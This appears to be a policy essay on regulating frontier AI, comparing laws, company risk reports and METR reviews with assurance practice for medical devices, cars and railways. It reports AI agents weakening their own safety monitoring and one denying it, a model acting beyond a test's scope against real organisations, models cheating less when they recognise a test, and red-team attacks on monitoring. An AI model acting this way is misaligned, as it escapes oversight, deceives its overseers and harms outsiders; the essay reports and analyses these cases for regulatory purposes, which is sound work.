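| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | Safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | None, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
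| New York's RAISE Act | Law that takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | None |
| Companies' own risk reports | Mostly voluntary | An argument that catastrophic risk is low | The company decides |

The EU AI Act obliges providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can show that it has done so. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Each of these providers decides which levels of risk it will accept, tests its model and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office. The law firm BCLP notes that the report is due before the model goes on the market. But the provider doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval, so this is closer to American self-certification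 of cars than to European type approval.

One part of the Code resembles the FDA's 510(k) route. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it shows that a new model is at least as safe as a reference model that has gone through the full assessment. This saves work on minor variants, but it could let safety decline gradually, as it can across a long chain of medical devices.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a developer can satisfy the framework requirement with a weak framework as long as it publishes and follows it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025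 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The most detailed evidence comes from the companies. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much longer and looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) has eight main claims, with sub-claims and a list of limitations. The claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" where a railway applicant would need a failure rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters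 off* reports that the overall rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in February to "low".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and its work on the August report is the closest thing so far to an independent assessment. The first part of that work is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

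Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the public version omits also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

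Doubt about the methods matters because a test that gives the same result whether or not there is a problem is hardly evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, that rating reduces the reader's estimate only to about 14%. A low rating that rests on a model's limited capabilities also becomes weaker with each more capable model.

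METR had earlier been in a similar position when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An outside assessor that checked only whether the conclusion was true would have missed that the argument for it was poor.

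The reviewers got much deeper access in the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The extra access made METR's opinion better informed, but the public can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative because the company thought it could help competitors.

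Medical regulators also read confidential files, and few people object. But the FDA can refuse an application, while METR can only publish its disagreement.

### Criteria and conditions fixed in advance

A developer that defines what counts as safe after seeing the test results can always pass. The IDx-DR team ruled this out by fixing its minimum sensitivity before the trial, and a frontier developer could do the same by filing its acceptance criteria with a regulator before the final tests. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies use explicit limits on risk to help set limits on capabilities. Under the EU Code, developers should also define and justify risk levels, though each chooses its own.

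Suppose a developer promises not to release a model unless its filters block at least 99% of a defined class of requests for help with a weapon. Outside testers would write the test requests after the developer had finished the filters. If the filters blocked all of 299 independent requests, the developer could say with 95% confidence that they met the criterion. But someone who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The criterion should therefore be based on what a determined person can achieve over many attempts.

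Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. Such a change can be an improvement, for instance if nobody could test the old wording. An outsider can more easily judge whether it is one if the developer records the new threshold and the reasons for it before learning how the next model performs.

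A stated numerical threshold can at least be challenged, as the TÜV assessors did with safe.trAIn's thresholds. That is an advantage even though critics can fairly say that nobody knows the right thresholds yet and that a premature number may give false confidence.

Frontier AI rules could also require **stated conditions of use**. A medical device has an intended use and an automated car has an ODD, but a frontier model has neither, so it is unclear which situations the tests should represent. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed in 2023 that developers of general-purpose AI borrow the ODD. This is difficult because users will ask a general model about anything, but a developer can specify the conditions it controls: who gets access, which filters run, which tools the model can use, and how long it may work without a person checking.

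Conditions like these would have been relevant to Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Any claim about the model's safety that assumed the filters were running therefore did not cover those chats.

### Plans for updates and expiry dates

After release, developers change models, their filters and the instructions they receive with each request. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but leaves the developer to decide what counts as substantial. A **pre-agreed plan for updates**, modelled on the FDA's PCCPs, would settle part of that question in advance. The developer might list "retraining to reduce refusals of harmless medical questions" and promise to repeat the weapon tests after each update, with the original release as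 the benchmark. It could then release any version that passed. A model from a larger training run, or one with a new ability to control a user's computer, would need a full assessment.

Anthropic set a rough precedent when it claimed that the verdict in its pilot report would also hold for future models within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. The weak point of any such plan is unexpected change. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. A plan can deal with this only by being narrow, so the FDA's advice to list a few specific changes is even more important here. The plan should also end as soon as a test shows an ability that the developer did not expect.

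Evidence can also go out of date even when the model stays the same, because users find new ways around the filters or give the model better tools. An **expiry date** would make the developer renew each piece of evidence or withdraw the claim it supports. The EU Code comes close, since it generally calls for an updated report every six months on a developer's most capable models. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed "dynamic" safety cases, in which developers link each claim to measurements that show when it may no longer hold.

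Anthropic's August report shows how quickly this matters. It covered models up to 15 July, and METR's two reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. The reviews were already partly out of date when they appeared, because METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by 22 September, according to its list of publications.

Events such as a published method for evading the filters, a new tool or an incident are often better triggers for repeating tests than fixed dates. Fixed dates are somewhat arbitrary, and developers may resent retesting a model that has caused no trouble. A date is still useful for catching the effects of changes that nobody noticed.

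### Assessors with a right of access

Frontier developers currently decide who examines their models and what those examiners see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It says that evaluators need expertise and independence from the developer, and should not own its shares. This access is generous by industry standards, but Anthropic grants it voluntarily.

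*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, METR has too few staff, and some of them, by METR's own account, have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These objections apply to METR's position more than to its findings, which have been fairly critical, but a regulator can't count on every assessor being as candid.

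Three-week exercises at two companies suggest that testers with access to a company's internal systems can find vulnerabilities that a reader of its documents would probably miss. In March 2026, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

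Congress has two competing designs for a law on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports mandatory audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. Under that draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

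Anthropic's draft bill requires no licence or professional standard for evaluators, who could certify themselves. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers this one of the draft's main faults and cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

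Bullock's worry is well founded, since the notified body for PIP's breast implants missed the industrial silicone in them even though it needed state designation. Anthropic's draft would keep the commercial incentive and drop the requirement for designation. A stricter law could require assessors to be licensed, let the regulator assign them, and guarantee them access to the logs, the staff, and the model with and without its safeguards. It could also stop developers from vetoing findings.

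Licensing is hard to staff because few people outside the companies have the skills. After the EU tightened its demands on notified bodies in 2017, many device makers waited more than a year for a certificate. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of device makers, so a few well-paid teams could do much of the work.

### Incident rates, frozen versions and logs

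California's incident report contains a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. Like NHTSA's crash order, it leaves out how much people used the product. Incident reports with usage figures would let regulators compare models and see whether a new version is worse.

Figures already exist for some incidents. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its cyber safeguards were off, and it had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%.

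A rate also depends on its denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, or one in 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same three and a fourth, or one in 120 million. The second rate looks far better only because most of the transcripts came from situations where such an incident could not have happened. A useful rule would define the denominator, for example as the number of runs in which the model had internet access.

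Companies may regard usage figures as trade secrets, but they could give them to the regulator in confidence or publish them in broad ranges. Unnoticed incidents are a harder problem, because nobody can count them. Anthropic missed the fourth case at first and found it while collecting transcripts for METR, which is another argument for access. The larger search also relied on Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, and a model may overlook the same things as the model it is checking.

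EPSF proposes that railways freeze the model and record its inputs so that investigators can find out what happened after an incident. The equivalent for a frontier AI developer would be to **keep every released version** of a model, including its filters and instructions, and **log what the model received and did**. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions that outside investigators should answer after an incident and the access they might need. AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which train detectors have never done, so METR added in October that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as their security systems.

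Investigators need the log to learn what happened and the frozen model to estimate how often it would happen again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so rerunning the frozen model on the same request can lead to different actions. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, investigators who repeat the task 43 times have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Storage is not a serious obstacle for text. At 10,000 words each, 133 million chats would take up about 8 terabytes, as much as one train camera produces in less than two days. Privacy is a much better objection, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Developers could delete ordinary chats after a short time, keep flagged ones longer, and open them to investigators only under legal safeguards. Some incidents would then leave no record, which is probably acceptable for chats but not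 for agents that work inside a company's own systems.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers at AISI and elsewhere have proposed combining this evidence in safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

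Arguments from inability are the easiest to make. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), working partly at AISI, published a template for one on cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them even when skilled people try to get its best performance. By August 2026, Mythos 5 had affected real organisations during a test, so developers of the strongest models would now find it very hard to make this argument about cyberattacks. METR's explanation of why misalignment risk was low is also largely an argument from inability, and it too will fail once models become capable enough.

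Work from 2025 therefore concentrates on safeguards. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues consider an AI agent inside an AI company that might try to smuggle out secret data. A red team has a model deliberately attack the company's monitoring. The developer then has to argue that the red team's attacks were at least as good as any the deployed agent could make, that the monitoring works as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developer has allowed for what the tests left out. The first claim is the hardest to support, because a capable model might hold back during tests.

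To assess the risk of people misusing an AI system, Clymer and colleagues (2025) estimate how much effort it takes to get past the developer's filters, then use that estimate to model how many people would give up. The developer can keep measuring that effort after release and so detect when the safety case no longer holds.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign a confidence level to a cyber safety case. They found the numbers hard to justify, but trying to produce them improved the argument. This suggests that regulators should at first use safety cases to find gaps rather than to prove that a model meets a numerical target. Anthropic's August report was useful in this way because METR could dispute particular claims in it.

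### Approval on the FDA pattern

Rules that require a safety case must also specify who makes the final decision. Under the leaked Anthropic draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim points out that the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. For a new drug or high-risk medical device, the burden is instead on the company, which must convince the FDA before it can sell the product.

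The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that frontier models should face the same burden. It wanted developers to prove safety at approval gates, pay fees that fund the regulator, and accept scrutiny throughout a model's life. AI Now, an American institute, was more cautious in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It observed that the FDA's greatest power is its control over entry to the market, and that this power has also forced companies to produce knowledge about their products that would not otherwise exist. It also stressed that the FDA asks whether a product works, a question the frontier AI laws leave out.

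Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), define approval regulation as a licence that depends on experiments meeting a minimum standard. They doubt that simply copying this model would suit frontier AI, partly because the "product" is hard to define, and they recommend that regulators first learn from lighter rules and better tests. That advice was sensible in 2024, but it depends on having time to learn. A government that shares their doubts could still license assessors and set fixed criteria now, since it would need both for an approval system later.

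The usual complaint about approval is that it causes delay, and delaying a useful model by a year does harm, for instance to patients it could have helped. To limit this, a frontier regulator could require approval only for a few models above a capability threshold, just as the FDA reserves its strictest route for the riskiest devices.

Deciding when to check a model is harder. The August report also covers Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic has no plans to release, so a check at the point of sale would miss it. Besides approval before sale, American drug law requires a company to submit its plans to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a check before the developer's own staff begin to use the model.

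## What does not carry over to frontier AI

Evidence in the three sectors rests on at least eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for general-purpose models. For example, a result of 299 passed test encounters is informative about an obstacle detector partly because the detector has a single task, obstacles aren't designed to deceive it, and it works the same way on a test track as on the line.

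| Assumption | Evidence that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Use is bounded | Coverage of an ODD, clinical studies for one intended use |
| An accepted reference system exists | Substantial equivalence, comparison with a driver |
| Harm is frequent enough to count | Crash rates, recall rates |
| Nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure | Failure rates from random samples |
| The component behaves the same in tests as in use | Every kind of test |
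| Safeguards fail independently of the component | Second detectors, monitors |
| Investigators can explain a failure | Replays, corrections after an incident |
| Evidence stays valid longer than it takes to collect | Clinical trials, road mileage |

### Use without limits

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without an ODD, evaluating the risk of a general model is "intractable", because the model has so many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore proposes assessing each application separately. Her scheme lists 17 areas of use, from journalism to defence, which an assessor combines with the kinds of user, the data and the people affected.

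McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the same robot can need different safeguards in different places. In a care home, engineers would limit the force it can use on frail people, while in a factory they would mainly make sure that maintenance staff can switch it off. The car standard ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a part separately from any vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor, which might drive one wheel or a whole axle.

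Particular deployments can still have limits. A hospital that uses a model only to draft discharge letters can define an intended use, test the model on old cases and have a doctor check every letter. These steps address harm from bad letters but do little about the harms that frontier AI laws target. Someone who wants help with a weapon won't use the hospital's tool, and a thief who copies the model's weights can ignore every condition of use.

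McDermid and colleagues compare such dangers to what aviation engineers call "particular risks", for example an engine that bursts and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Checking each system separately would miss that danger. By the same reasoning, a general model needs an assessment of its own as well as one for each application.

### No accepted reference system

"As careful as a human expert" would be a poor acceptance criterion for a frontier model, even though it sounds like the UN standard for self-driving vehicles, because no person does the model's job at the same scale. A chemistry teacher who answers 1,000 questions a year and accidentally reveals something dangerous in one answer out of 100,000 would do so once a century. A model with the same error rate that answers a billion chemistry questions a year would do so 10,000 times a year.

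Developers can instead compare what people can do with and without the model. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. This comparison is a useful measure of how much danger the model adds, but it does not establish how much is acceptable.

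An earlier model is also a weak reference system. EU railway law requires a reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use, and a few months on the market is very little time to prove that.

### What a quiet year shows

By the 3/n rule, one year without a catastrophe is compatible with an average of up to three a year. A regulator who starts with some idea of the risk learns little more from that year. Suppose the regulator thinks a model is equally likely to have a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The probability of a year without one is 90% if the risk is the higher figure and almost 100% if it is the lower, so after such a year the probability that the model has the higher risk falls only from 50% to 47%. It would take 28 years without a catastrophe to bring it below 5%.

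Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. Ten billion harmless conversations support an upper limit of three catastrophes per ten billion, which is still three a year if people have ten billion conversations with the model each year. And hardly any of those conversations could have led to a catastrophe.

Human extinction is also hard to fit into the usual risk calculation, in which engineers combine the probability of harm with its severity, because the severity appears to be infinite. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) acknowledge this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and turn to a principle from British safety law, under which a company reduces risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This avoids multiplying by infinity, but the company still can't tell when to stop, because hardly any effort is disproportionate when the possible loss is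 unlimited.

The best reply is to count smaller events. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a central belief of safety engineering, that organisations can often foresee catastrophic accidents if they learn from near misses. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting how often a safeguard intervenes. If it intervenes 500 times a month with one version of a model and 2,000 times with the next under similar use, the developer has a warning before anyone is hurt.

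Somebody still has to act on the evidence. OpenAI missed several warning signs before its models breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Users who search for weaknesses

A detector's failure rate on a fair sample of pedestrians helps engineers estimate how often it will fail on the road, because pedestrians don't choose their clothes to fool it. People who want a frontier model's help with an attack, however, look for the requests it handles worst. Once one of them publishes a wording that works, others can copy it, and a failure rate of one in a million can rise to almost 100% for those who do.

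McDermid and colleagues observed in early 2025 that safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to bypass AI models' safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. They add that the importance of this gap depends on where people use the model. For example, a successful bypass that produces a rude poem is harmless.

Khlaaf answers that a safety assessment can treat an attack as one type of hazard, with security specialists supplying that part of the analysis. She also objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming", by which they often mean searching a model for harmful outputs. In security, red teaming tests whether an organisation notices and responds to a staged attack, and a developer needs both kinds of testing.

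Her approach ensures that the analysis includes attackers, but it can't supply a failure rate, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers. The effort skilled testers need to succeed is probably a better measure. Car regulators have already accepted something similar for hackers. UN Regulation No 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life but sets no permitted rate of successful attacks.

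### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models records of both and asked them to identify which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

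Measures of evaluation awareness show whether a model can recognise a test, but the model might do so without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it is told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

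In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, reviewers found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

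The trend does not hold for every model. Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate is only weak reassurance, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

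*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a safety claim can fail when a model behaves better in tests than in real use. The model schemes in 5% of tests, and the permitted limit is 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, and the claim that the model is within the limit is false. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely.

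Their remedy is to draw weaker conclusions from tests. A model that does something dangerous in a test is able to do it, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested. But a low rate of misbehaviour supports a claim only about the test, until evaluators repeat the tasks under conditions that match real use and compare the results. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones, as Anthropic concedes about its own.

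Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to detect the laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers helped to expose the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU now requires road tests as well. Frontier AI regulators could likewise check test results against behaviour in actual use. However, the Volkswagen investigators had an easier task, because engineers had written the test detection into software that other engineers could read.

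### Safeguards within the model's reach

Fog can blind a car's camera and lidar at the same time, but the camera can't switch off the lidar, whereas an AI agent may be able to weaken the system that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

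Safeguards can also share a model's weaknesses even when the model doesn't interfere with them. McDermid and colleagues doubt arguments that rely on one AI for assurance about another, because two models trained on the same data, or adapted from the same original model, probably have similar limitations. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it monitors all external use in which the model works with tools. It also reports that Astra has lower "monitorability" (roughly, how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does) than GPT-5.6 Sol. If monitorability keeps falling, monitoring will become less effective as models become more capable.

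Developers can respond by putting some safeguards beyond the model's control. An agent acts through commands, and an ordinary program can refuse any command that would alter the logs or the monitor. Engineers can completely specify the rule "no agent may write to this file", so they can verify the program much more thoroughly than they could verify an obstacle detector. But the program can't stop an agent from persuading an employee to change the setting, and it can't judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

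### Explaining a failure afterwards

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside models, but McDermid and colleagues consider a full understanding unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models, which have millions of weights. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda explains how his team turned to testing its methods on safety problems in today's models.

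Investigators need an explanation because the right correction depends on the cause. When a model acts against its instructions, Anthropic wants to know whether it made an ordinary mistake or was hiding what it was doing. More training examples may help correct a mistake, but they might teach a model that was hiding its actions to hide them better. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for its agents' behaviour when it disclosed the October cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

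Partial explanations are improving. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that researchers using this method found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic says such techniques make unsafe behaviour easier to detect, but a sign that a model recognised a test doesn't by itself explain what the model then did.

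The sectors don't have complete explanations either. Nobody can say exactly why a detector missed a person, but investigators can brighten the image and rerun the frozen model to see whether it finds them. They could test an agent similarly by removing one instruction and repeating the task 100 times. If the misbehaviour falls from 30 runs in 100 to none, the instruction probably contributed to it, even if the mechanism remains unknown.

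### Three versions in five months

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. The card for Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. These versions came about eleven weeks apart. At that pace, four or five newer versions would be released during a year-long study.

Even quick evaluations go out of date. On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2. When they appeared with the model's release in November, METR was already referring readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information.

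Some evidence stays valid when the developer replaces the model. For example, a verified program that protects the logs remains verified as long as it and the system around it stay the same. Developers can rerun automated tests on every version, which suits the continually updated safety cases that McDermid and colleagues expect frontier models to need. Tests by skilled human attackers are harder to speed up.

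A regulator could also reject the premise that frontier models are released too often for long trials, because developers choose how often they release. A device maker can't sell an untested version because the trial would take too long. Waiting for evidence would delay useful models and might favour competitors in countries with looser rules, but these drawbacks don't strengthen the evidence for releasing a model sooner.

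### Whether established safety engineering applies

Some people see these obstacles mainly as a reason to use existing methods properly. Tech Policy Press's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* recommends borrowing systematically from aviation, medicines and cybersecurity, so that AI regulators don't have to relearn hard lessons.

Khlaaf agrees in principle but rejects techniques designed for hardware, since they assume that parts fail at random and at known rates. She prefers analysis of the whole system, as in the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. She also objects when developers equate safety with alignment, because a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still hurt people. The car industry's work on SOTIF starts from a similar point. Khlaaf accepts, however, that it is hard to set a tolerable level of risk for AI and that formal verification and comparable techniques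 don't yet transfer to learned models.

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. They criticise a line of work, including *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), in which a developer typically argues shortly before release that tests have found no unacceptable danger. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that flight tests are only one step. A developer who followed that example would look for hazards before training and might leave certain texts about weapons out of the data.

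Frontier AI developers don't yet seem to identify hazards systematically. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) finds that their safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method. The paper applies STPA, an established method that looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, including the people in it.

Others doubt that the old methods are enough, or even helpful. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) supports safety cases, but states that handing human tasks to AI "fundamentally challenges" engineering standards that depend on a high degree of control. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases for frontier AI because of how they affect people's reasoning, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety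 case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, but concede that many quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI.

The two sides are closer on procedure than they sound. Few people would object to a list of hazards, a named person responsible for each, and a record of what the company did about them. They differ more on how much confidence good procedure can justify, and the aircraft analogy is weak on this point. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can calculate the load it will bear, but a developer who removes weapons texts from the training data can't calculate what the model will still work out from the rest. As Khlaaf herself writes, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Tests therefore matter more for a frontier model than for a wing, so a model's ability to recognise them weakens the safety argument more.

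### Copying the weaknesses as well

A frontier AI law could also import faults from established practice. Feakins and colleagues compare AI companies' safety levels to safety integrity levels (SILs) and suggest developing similar standards, while noting that engineers have long had reservations about SILs. On the railways, a SIL corresponds to a failure rate, although uncertain inputs can shift the assigned SIL by a whole level. An AI company's level specifies which safeguards a model of a given capability needs, but not how often those safeguards may fail. Calling both "levels" could make the AI version look more quantitative than it is.

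People often cite the FDA as a model for regulating frontier AI. It authorised IDx-DR after a strict trial, but it also authorised 218 AI devices that, according to their public documents, had no clinical performance study. Copying the FDA's procedures could just as easily lead to authorisations without such a study, so a legislature that wants evidence like the IDx-DR trial's would have to require such trials by law.
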